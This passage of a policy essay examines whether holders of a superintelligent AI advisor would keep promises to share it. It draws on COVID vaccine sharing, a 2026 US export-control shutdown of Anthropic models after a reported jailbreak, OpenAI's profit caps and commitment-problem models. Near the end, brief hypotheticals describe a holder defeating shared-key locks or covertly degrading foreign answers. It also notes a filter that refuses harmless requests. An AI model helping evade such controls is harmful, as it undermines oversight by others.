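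Members were supposed to decide by December 2022 whether to include tests and treatments. They ended those talks in early 2024 without agreeing to include either, which Knowledge Ecology International's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP* calls a "damp squib".

### Were patents the real obstacle?

Drug companies replied that patents were not the main reason for the shortage. Thomas Cueni, head of their international federation, blamed barriers to trade, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in May 2021 that the company's vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries, and inexperienced manufacturers would compete for them. Messenger-RNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, were also new, so few people knew how to produce them.

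Moderna's conduct supports part of this reply. In October 2020 it promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no independent manufacturer brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021, so freedom from patent claims was clearly not enough. But the companies had the missing skills and could teach them when they wanted to. The Swiss manufacturer Lonza signed an agreement with Moderna in May 2020 and was making Moderna's vaccine by early 2021.

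In May 2020, WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool, a voluntary scheme that invited companies to share patents, data and manufacturing methods. Bourla called the idea "nonsense", and none of the leading vaccine manufacturers joined. The first licence, in November 2021, was for an antibody test from Spain's national research council. The US National Institutes of Health licensed 11 technologies through the pool in 2022, including a protein design used in several vaccines. The pool got its first complete vaccine in August 2023, from the Taiwanese company Medigen, three months after WHO declared the emergency over.

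WHO then tried to go ahead without the companies' help. In June 2021 it chose a group in South Africa to develop messenger-RNA technology and teach it to manufacturers in other countries. Moderna and Pfizer did not share their methods, so the Cape Town company Afrigen worked from public information, including the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine. Afrigen had made small laboratory batches by early 2022. WHO officials said help from an experienced manufacturer would have saved a year or more.

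Afrigen passed its methods to partners in more than a dozen countries, but by the end of 2024 the programme had not produced a licensed vaccine. By then there was little demand for new COVID-19 vaccines, and the partners were looking at other diseases. The programme shows that outsiders can sometimes rebuild knowledge that its holder won't share, but it took too long to help in the pandemic.

Those who hold knowledge can share it and still choose who benefits. Companies voluntarily licensed some COVID-19 drugs and passed on manufacturing know-how, which compulsory licences could not provide. But the terms excluded many countries. According to IPWatchdog, the licences left 85.3% of people in upper-middle-income countries without access to any of the four drugs the US trade commission studied. Manufacturers could have used the same know-how to supply those people too.

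The companies' argument about skills may favour sharing an advisor. Afrigen needed someone to explain why a batch had failed and what to change. A superintelligent advisor could do that for a thousand factories, so a recipient would gain far more from asking it questions than from a patent or a published recipe. The recipient would still need materials and machines, and those in use at one factory aren't available to another.

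### What holders would probably share

Whether a holder shares advice will probably depend on what it would lose by doing so.

| Kind of advice | What sharing costs the holder | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers in mathematics and basic science | Almost nothing, and it gains prestige | Widely shared, often published |
| General guidance on health, farming and teaching | Little, unless it competes with a product the holder sells | Mostly shared |
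| Answers to a country's own questions in normal times | Some computing power | Shared up to a limit, or sold |
| The same answers in an emergency that also affects the holder | Computing power it wants for itself | Delayed or cut |
| New drugs, materials and industrial processes | Profit and an advantage over competitors | Shared late, at a price or with chosen partners |
| Market forecasts, bargaining and military advice | Most of the advantage | Held back, except perhaps from close allies |
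| Help with weapons or dangerous pathogens | Its own security | Refused, along with some legitimate questions |

This prediction rests on incentives, and the boundaries won't be neat. A treatment for malaria might be easy to share if the holder's companies don't sell malaria drugs, and much harder if they do. A holder worried about biological weapons might refuse so many questions about viruses that a foreign laboratory could no longer use the advisor for vaccine research.

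A poor country could therefore receive much valuable advice on treating its sick and improving its harvests, but still have to negotiate with the holder over minerals or debt without the advisor's best help.

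## What happened when access to leading AI models came under pressure?

In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two leading American AI models overnight. The US government ordered the cut because it worried about what some foreigners might do with the models, not because the United States was short of either one.

### From release to shutdown

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered it only through its Project Glasswing programme, to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and the general public could use it.

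At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter placed both models under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to supply them to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, and faced penalties for doing so without one. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

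Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. That night it asked Amazon's cloud business to do the same in every region, LBC reported.

Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls this the first export control to target specific AI models. Its legal basis was uncertain. Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical data pass to a foreigner, but these models stayed on American servers and foreigners only used them remotely. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that lawyers can still debate whether existing law covers such access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the order was not tested in court.

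The order to Anthropic also took much less time than the public fight in 1980 over India's fuel for Tarapur. The government needed only a letter, which it did not publish.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Available to the public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | Switched off | Switched off | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Switched off | More than 100 US organisations | About 20 companies |
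| 1–8 July | Available worldwide | Selected US organisations, with foreign partners waiting | Limited preview |

### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold back the new models. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, possibly within a few weeks. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would misuse such systems, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

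The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem. Sacks said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as Anthropic had fixed it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It called the flaw narrow and said the weaknesses it had seen Fable 5 find were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, companies could hardly release new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

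Anthropic later tested other models on the one demonstration of an actual attack in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested could produce the same result, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, cutting off foreigners did little to keep this ability from America's rivals.

Anthropic's account calls for some caution because the company had a great deal of money at stake. It says that researchers at a Commerce Department testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong, but this is its own report of their opinion. The government may also have had other reasons for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

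The government still had a reasonable argument for acting first. Anthropic itself had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Officials could restore access later if they were wrong, but they couldn't undo a cyberattack. But this argument supports a pause better than it supports a ban on foreigners, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Officials may have used export controls because they were the quickest power available.

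A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk after the dispute, and Anthropic was challenging this in court. The administration said the order was unrelated to the dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, linked the two in a post on X, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The dispute may have made officials less patient, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had better relations, to limit a release.

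### What the allies asked for

The order applied to allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access with everyone else. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Another official told the New York Post that an exemption even for a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*).

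The official's point was reasonable, since exempting Britain would have meant checking who was British, and Anthropic had no quick way to do that. But a government could have named particular British agencies or companies, as the American government did two weeks later for organisations in the United States.

The G7's leaders met in Evian, France, that week. Andrea Renda, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six countries were "quite annoyed and upset". French President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe needed Mythos to protect its power, water and health systems, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Anthropic had given Canada's government access to Mythos earlier in June, and the government took the order as a warning about relying on a few American companies.

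Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" abroad use the most advanced models. The Commerce Department used the same phrase for American organisations when it first relaxed the order, on 26 June, and more than 100 of them regained access to Mythos 5. The department also let their foreign employees use it, so a French engineer at an approved American company could apparently use Mythos 5 while the French government could not.

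Allies kept some access to advanced AI. Anthropic had given about 200 institutions in 15 countries an older version, Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The order covered only the two new models, so those institutions may have kept the older one. In cyber defence, though, an older model may miss weaknesses that an attacker with the newer one can find.

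### The terms of the return

Trump's tone had changed by 19 June, when he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he might ease the restrictions (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. The public had been able to use it for only about three of its first 22 days.

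By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measure, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refused harmless programming requests more often, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful.

The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with US officials on the release of future models. Anthropic added that it would give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. These terms give the American government more opportunity to object before foreigners become customers, but give other governments no say.

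It is hard to know whether the allies' complaints sped up the return. The government also had commercial reasons to relent, because it was trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites a technology industry source who said foreign customers would be more reluctant to commit if they thought Washington could switch a model off. More than 170 technology executives also signed a letter warning that the restrictions deprived cyber defenders of their best tools, according to DW.

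Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 than American ones. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to expand access to its partners at home and abroad, and the EU was still seeking access in early July. By then the allies had regained access to Fable 5, like any other customer, but they had no guarantee of keeping it. The Commerce Department could still withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

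Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the administration's approach as volatile. Even if every cut in access is short, this volatility matters to a foreign hospital or power company, which has to decide whether to build its work around a service that could disappear on a Friday evening. It may choose a worse model that it can run on its own computers.

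### OpenAI waits without an order

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. At the government's request, OpenAI began on 26 June with a preview for around 20 companies instead of a general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described this as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June under which companies could choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "on a customer by customer basis". After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to expect the government to issue an order if it refused.

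In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The company released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. The delay was only 13 days, and most American companies had to wait as well. Still, the government had got a company to withhold a product from nearly all its customers without using any legal power.

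### Selling access and promising it

Nobody had pledged to share these models with the allies. Anthropic was selling a service, and the American government had not promised to let it continue, so no delivery ratio can be calculated. The episode is weaker evidence about whether pledges are kept than India's halt to vaccine exports, which stopped doses that COVAX had already ordered and partly paid for.

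A formal pledge might have made the government slower to act. Carter fought for India's fuel partly because the United States had guaranteed it. But the Commerce Department acted within days of the models' release, on evidence that experts disputed, and against the wishes of the company and its allies. A pledge made by Anthropic alone would probably not have stopped the department, because the company had to comply.

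Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also far from superintelligent. Anthropic's other models stayed available and competitors offered alternatives, so most customers could keep working. A superintelligent advisor might have no close substitute. Customers would then lose much more if access were cut and would push harder to restore it, but the government would also have more to fear from misuse and more to gain by keeping the advisor to itself. The events of June 2026 give little guidance on whether the customers' pressure or the government's motives would prevail.

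However, a company could probably switch off an online superintelligent advisor just as quickly. The government ordered the cut even though it did not need the foreigners' share for its own people, so more computers would not have prevented it. More computers would help a holder that had too few to serve everyone.

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have made their own promises to share, and OpenAI's are the best known. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It later became more secretive, and in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it did not disclose the model's size or training data, citing competition and safety. It still gives some work away, including the mathematical proofs it published in October 2026.

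Google DeepMind followed a similar path with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It published the code in 2021 and added a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures a year later. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered outsiders a website that limited what they could study. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to design drugs. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November, but only for non-commercial use.

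In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it has over artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit everyone, and says its primary duty is to humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Like Article IV of the NPT, the charter specifies no amount, date or recipient, so OpenAI could keep nearly all the proceeds and still claim to have honoured it.

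In 2019 OpenAI made a more exact promise. It created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

OpenAI removed the caps altogether in October 2025. In May, Altman had argued that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Investors were also pressing for a change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was leading a $40 billion investment that could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

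The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also kept the power to appoint the company's board. Whether it gained financially from the change depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total before the non-profit received anything:

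| OpenAI's eventual value | Non-profit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is hypothetical, and the table ignores later share issues, which could shrink the foundation's percentage. The table also omits the foundation's right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the last row. But the pattern would be similar with other figures. The foundation does better if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if it becomes enormously rich. The caps were meant for that second outcome, which a superintelligent advisor might bring about.

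The restructuring did give the charity something definite sooner. The foundation said it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks, but set no deadline. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 non-profits in the United States. The grants may be useful, but they are a narrow start for an organisation whose stated beneficiary is all of humanity.

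No outside recipient could sue to keep the caps. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the restructuring, and they used that leverage to obtain concessions. One concession requires the company's directors to put its mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. None guarantees people in other countries a share of the profits, and no official represented those people in the negotiations.

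## What would make a promise to share a superintelligent advisor credible?

OpenAI dropped its profit cap once keeping it became expensive, and the people abroad who might have gained from the cap had no way to stop the company. To be credible, a promise to share a superintelligent advisor would need to hold even when keeping it is expensive and the people it is meant to benefit can't enforce it.

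### A simple condition

The condition below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. As with a contract, a self-interested holder keeps its promise when *C* ≤ *L*. *C* is what sharing costs the holder at that moment. *L* is what it expects to lose by breaking the promise, and it has three parts:

- future cooperation, such as trade and data that others would stop offering;
- leverage that the recipients can use at once;
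- penalties from courts or other governments.

The table works this out in billions of dollars a year.

| Situation | *C* | Cooperation | Leverage | Penalties | *L* | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm; the holder needs the recipients | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Kept |
| Pressure; the holder needs the recipients | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Kept |
| Calm; the advisor has replaced most of what the recipients supply | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Kept |
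| Pressure; the advisor has replaced most of what the recipients supply | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Broken |

In the last row, the holder would break its promise even if sharing still cost only 6. In the third row, the holder keeps its promise only while the cost of sharing is low, so recipients could have years of reliable access and learn very little about how it would behave in a crisis.

### Promises made before power shifts

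Political scientists have studied this difficulty as a cause of war. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may fight even though a settlement would leave both better off, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this can happen when power shifts far and fast enough, even if each side knows everything about the other.

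Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year for two years. A war costs each of them 20, and the winner takes all the remaining income. The state that is stronger now has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting at once is worth 70% of 200, minus 20, which is 120. Next year its chance falls to 10%, so a war would no longer be worth its cost and the other, rising state could keep everything. The most the rising state can credibly offer is this year's 100, which is less than 120, so the declining state attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state 130 over the two years, but the rising state would have had no reason to pay the last 30 in the second year.

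A country asked to support another's superintelligent advisor has a similar problem. It may be asked to supply chips or data, or to give up its own AI programme, in return for benefits that arrive after the balance of power has changed. If it doesn't believe the promise, it will refuse, so a holder that intends to share has a reason to want its promise to be binding.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this literature to the question of how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed what even an aggressive government expected to gain, since such a government could otherwise feign restraint until it was strong enough. A financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial after AI had made the economy many times larger. Leaders also change,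 so even an honest promise may pass to successors who never supported it. In 1978, Congress restricted the nuclear fuel exports that an earlier US government had guaranteed for India's Tarapur plant fifteen years before.

Sharing a superintelligent advisor is a smaller sacrifice for its holder than giving up the chance to dominate its rivals. But the holder has to continue sharing, whereas it can keep a promise of restraint by doing nothing.

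### How recipients could lose their leverage

Indonesia received offers of help within months in 2007 because laboratories needed its bird flu samples. The holder of a superintelligent advisor might design a vaccine without such samples, using a sequence someone else had published or a forecast of how the virus would mutate. Countries rich in species can refuse a company's next request for a microbe, but a company that can design the enzyme it wants has less need to ask. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can threaten to leave. That threat would still matter, though less to a holder whose advisor had greatly improved its missile defences.

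Meanwhile, *C* may rise, because a more capable advisor gives its holder a larger advantage over everyone without one. Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most to national strategy. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, warns that the leading country might eventually be able to abandon nearly all its commitments with little penalty. Other governments may refuse to make deals if they believe this, even if it is false.

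Formal penalties may not be enough to make the promise credible. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can only report a violation, and that the UN Security Council is responsible for imposing sanctions. The United States and China, the countries most likely to hold such an advisor, can each veto the Council's decisions.

A country that supplies physical goods, such as minerals or machine parts, would probably keep its bargaining power longer than one that supplies information, in the form of virus samples or hospital records. An advisor that only answers questions could explain how to build a machine for printing advanced chips, but its holder would still need copper and electricity, and building the machine might take years.

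### Why a holder might keep its word anyway

Sharing could come to take so little of the holder's computing power that a small *L* is enough to make the promise credible, at least until an emergency makes the holder want all of that power for itself.

A holder may also value its reputation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. It concludes that, without technical enforcement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. It adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with those that lack it, which is uncertain. The loss-of-leverage argument therefore weakens the reputation argument too.

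Domestic law looks more promising, because a holder that no longer fears foreign governments may still obey its own courts. But parliaments can pass laws that are too weak to bind the government, or repeal them later. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded this in 2023. Britain wrote the target into law in 2015 but cut its aid to 0.5% in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic. The law required ministers only to explain a missed target to Parliament. A law that let foreign beneficiaries sue would be stronger, but legislators have little reason to pass one for people who cannot vote for them.

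A rival supplier may do more than a court to make the promise credible. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. With a lead that short, a holder that cuts off a recipient may lose that recipient to the competitor, and the recipient loses only a few months of progress. This protection disappears if the leader's advisor helps the leader pull far ahead.

The advisor could also help design better agreements. It might find terms that both sides prefer, or invent an inspection method that reveals cheating without revealing secrets. Recipients would have good reason to distrust such advice, since the holder controls the system and could also ask it for loopholes. But they could check some of the advice themselves. For example, if the advisor proposed an encryption method and gave a mathematical proof that it was secure, they could check the proof with their own software.

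### Sharing before the lead is decisive

One remedy is to share while the recipient could still catch up. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, model a race between a leader and a laggard. Research may bring discoveries, but it can also cause accidents that hurt both sides. A pact between them works like this:

1. The laggard stops its research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.
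3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends and they race.
4. The game finishes when one side achieves a breakthrough, called transformative AI. The leader does not share its last discovery before that point.

Money would work less well in this model. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once the laggard was too far behind to threaten it. If it paid in full at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

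However, whether the pact holds depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. Under other assumptions the pact can survive a very large gap, for instance if accidents would be so harmful that the leader would rather keep sharing than have the laggard race.

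In the model, knowledge is a quantity that one side can hand to the other. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that knowledge also includes a way of interpreting evidence. A record of past discoveries may be of little use to people who did not take part in the work, as South African scientists found when they tried to copy Moderna's vaccine from public information.

A greater limitation is that the game ends at the breakthrough. The laggard receives a growing stock of ordinary discoveries and then loses the race, and the model doesn't cover whether the winner would share the breakthrough itself. The model supports sharing before a superintelligent advisor exists, which has some value because the leader can't take that knowledge back, but it offers little reassurance about access to the advisor.

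Early sharing also carries security risks. Dennis and colleagues note that a laggard may race after all if shared technology brings it closer to the leader. Methods for keeping AI under control are probably the safest to share first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares sharing them to giving the Soviet Union the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and argues that it would signal a wish to cooperate. Justen suggests proceeding in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke the agreement.

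### Profit-sharing clauses and equity

The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019 by Cullen O'Keefe and others, would have AI companies promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues explain that the threshold might be a tangible fraction of the world's output. Companies would sign before they know whether their profits will ever reach the threshold.

This makes signing cheap. Suppose a company sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $1 trillion a year above the threshold, and promises 10% of it. The expected cost is $100 million a year, which the company might consider a fair price for goodwill. If the windfall comes, it owes $100 billion a year and has a strong incentive to avoid paying. It could move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or its government could nationalise it.

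The clause might also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from a model in which firms that take fewer precautions finish sooner, so each firm's shortcuts push its rivals to do the same. A clause that reduces the winner's profit should weaken that pressure, provided the firms believe they will have to pay.

Shares give recipients a firmer claim, because recipients own part of the company before the windfall arrives. Dennis and colleagues describe an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. It could invest in many companies, so it wouldn't have to guess which one would succeed. But a company can reinvest its profits for decades and pay no dividend. Its home government can also freeze foreigners' assets, as Western governments did in 2022 with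 about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Iran held a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, but received no uranium from it.

Shares could also serve as a penalty. Justen mentions escrow, in which each side deposits something valuable with a neutral party and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. A fixed sum would become a weaker deterrent as the holder grew richer, but a deposit of the company's own shares would grow in value with the company. A 5% stake would be worth $50 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion, and $500 billion if it were worth $10 trillion. The holder's government might still cancel the shares.

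Profit-sharing and equity add the least security risk of the remedies here, since nobody can learn to make a pathogen from a dividend, although a recipient could spend it on chips for a dangerous project. They also provide the least of what an advisor offers, because even a large dividend won't let a health ministry buy answers that the holder refuses to sell.

### Copies and computing power abroad

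A copy of the advisor running on a recipient's own servers would keep working after the holder cut the connection. The American government switched off Anthropic's online models with a letter, which it could not have done to such a copy. States could also build a shared pool of computing power, which Dennis and colleagues compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. The pool would protect members only if they already had a model to run on it.

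Local copies can fail in less obvious ways. The holder might build in a remote lock, or it might stop sending updates and the copy would gradually fall behind. If a copy in one country served ten others, the host would become a new holder. In an epidemic, the host might keep the computing power for its own hospitals, much as India kept its vaccine.

The security risk is also the greatest here. A thief who obtained the model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had yet reached the third of the think tank RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in ten years is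 then 18% with one site and 87% with ten.

A holder could reduce the danger by placing copies of weaker models abroad. Justen suggests sharing models one to three generations old, or narrow ones built for a purpose such as healthcare. An older medical model would keep a hospital running through a dispute, so the recipient would have less to fear from losing access to the holder's newest model. The older model would not help the recipient much in negotiating with the holder. This approach seems to balance reliability and safety better than sending the newest model to every recipient or keeping every copy at home.

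### Shared control over use

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Money and monitored access usually count as benefits, while a model's weights, or a veto over how the leading country uses its AI, would count as power. He argues that a country asked to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme may demand power, because the leading country can withdraw most benefits.

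Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a claim to benefit from a technology and a right to a say in how it is governed. The two are morally separable, but recipients may struggle to secure the benefit without having a say.

The most direct form of shared control would use keys. Finke refers to proposals in which the parties to an AI treaty would collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could stop its use by withholding them. For an advisor, the data centre might run only if five of seven governments renewed their permission each month. If the holder cut off the others, they could refuse to renew, and the holder would lose the advisor too. *L* would then increase with the advisor's value, so this remedy addresses the loss of leverage better than any other remedy.

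This arrangement depends on technology that may not work. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes in his analysis that treaty members will not have it. A holder could secretly build a second data centre without locks, or ask the advisor how to defeat them. The other governments could also abuse their keys by demanding concessions during an epidemic. A country without a key would depend on the goodwill of seven governments instead of one.

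Other proposals borrow from nuclear inspection. Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would promote access and benefit-sharing and check that countries regulate advanced AI. Only countries that complied could import the best chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, in which access depends on accepting inspection, and outlines graduated responses to violations. These schemes would reassure the holder more than the recipients, because the countries that control the chips would probably also hold the advisor. Graduated responses would help recipients more if they also bound the holder, for example by requiring it to give notice before it cut anyone off.

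Belfield's other suggestion, an American-led project with allied governments and companies, would make the allies partners from the start. They could learn how the system works and might notice early if the United States planned to exclude them. Countries outside the alliance would not have this protection.

Shared control also requires recipients to be able to detect a broken promise. The holder could break its promise without cutting anyone off, by answering foreign questions more slowly or with a weaker model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two AI firms that agree to slow their development. When the danger from AI is in a middle range, the agreement lasts only if each firm can detect the other's cheating quickly enough. The paper mentions outside evaluators working inside the companies as one way to do this. Evaluators chosen by recipients could send the same hard questions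 through the domestic and foreign services and compare the answers. The holder would have to give them inside access, and any of them could be a spy.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to control atomic energy while sharing its benefits. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and it tested its own in 1949. Each government feared being vulnerable partway through the process, and a plan to hand over control of an advisor in stages would raise the same fear.

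### How far the comparison reaches

The evidence from reactors, vaccines and genetic resources comes from a handful of cases that are not independent of one another. The United States was a leading holder in several, so part of the pattern may reflect American politics. Arrangements that worked well also attract less attention than disputes, which may make holders look less reliable than they are.

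The goods also differ, because a holder can copy advice but not vaccines or reactors. No earlier holder came close to not needing everyone else. The United States perhaps came closest when it alone had the bomb, but that monopoly lasted only four years.

Companies may also behave differently from governments. They want customers and have to obey courts, but they can be sold or restructured. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government. They averaged 53% on sharing information. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 100%, and six companies scored 25%. The promises were loosely worded and some companies may have shared information privately, so the scores are a rough guide. But they suggest that companies in the same industry can differ widely in how well they keep a shared pledge.

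If a private company owned the advisor, a recipient would need both the company and its government to keep the promise. If each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the recipient would have an 81% chance of getting what it was promised.
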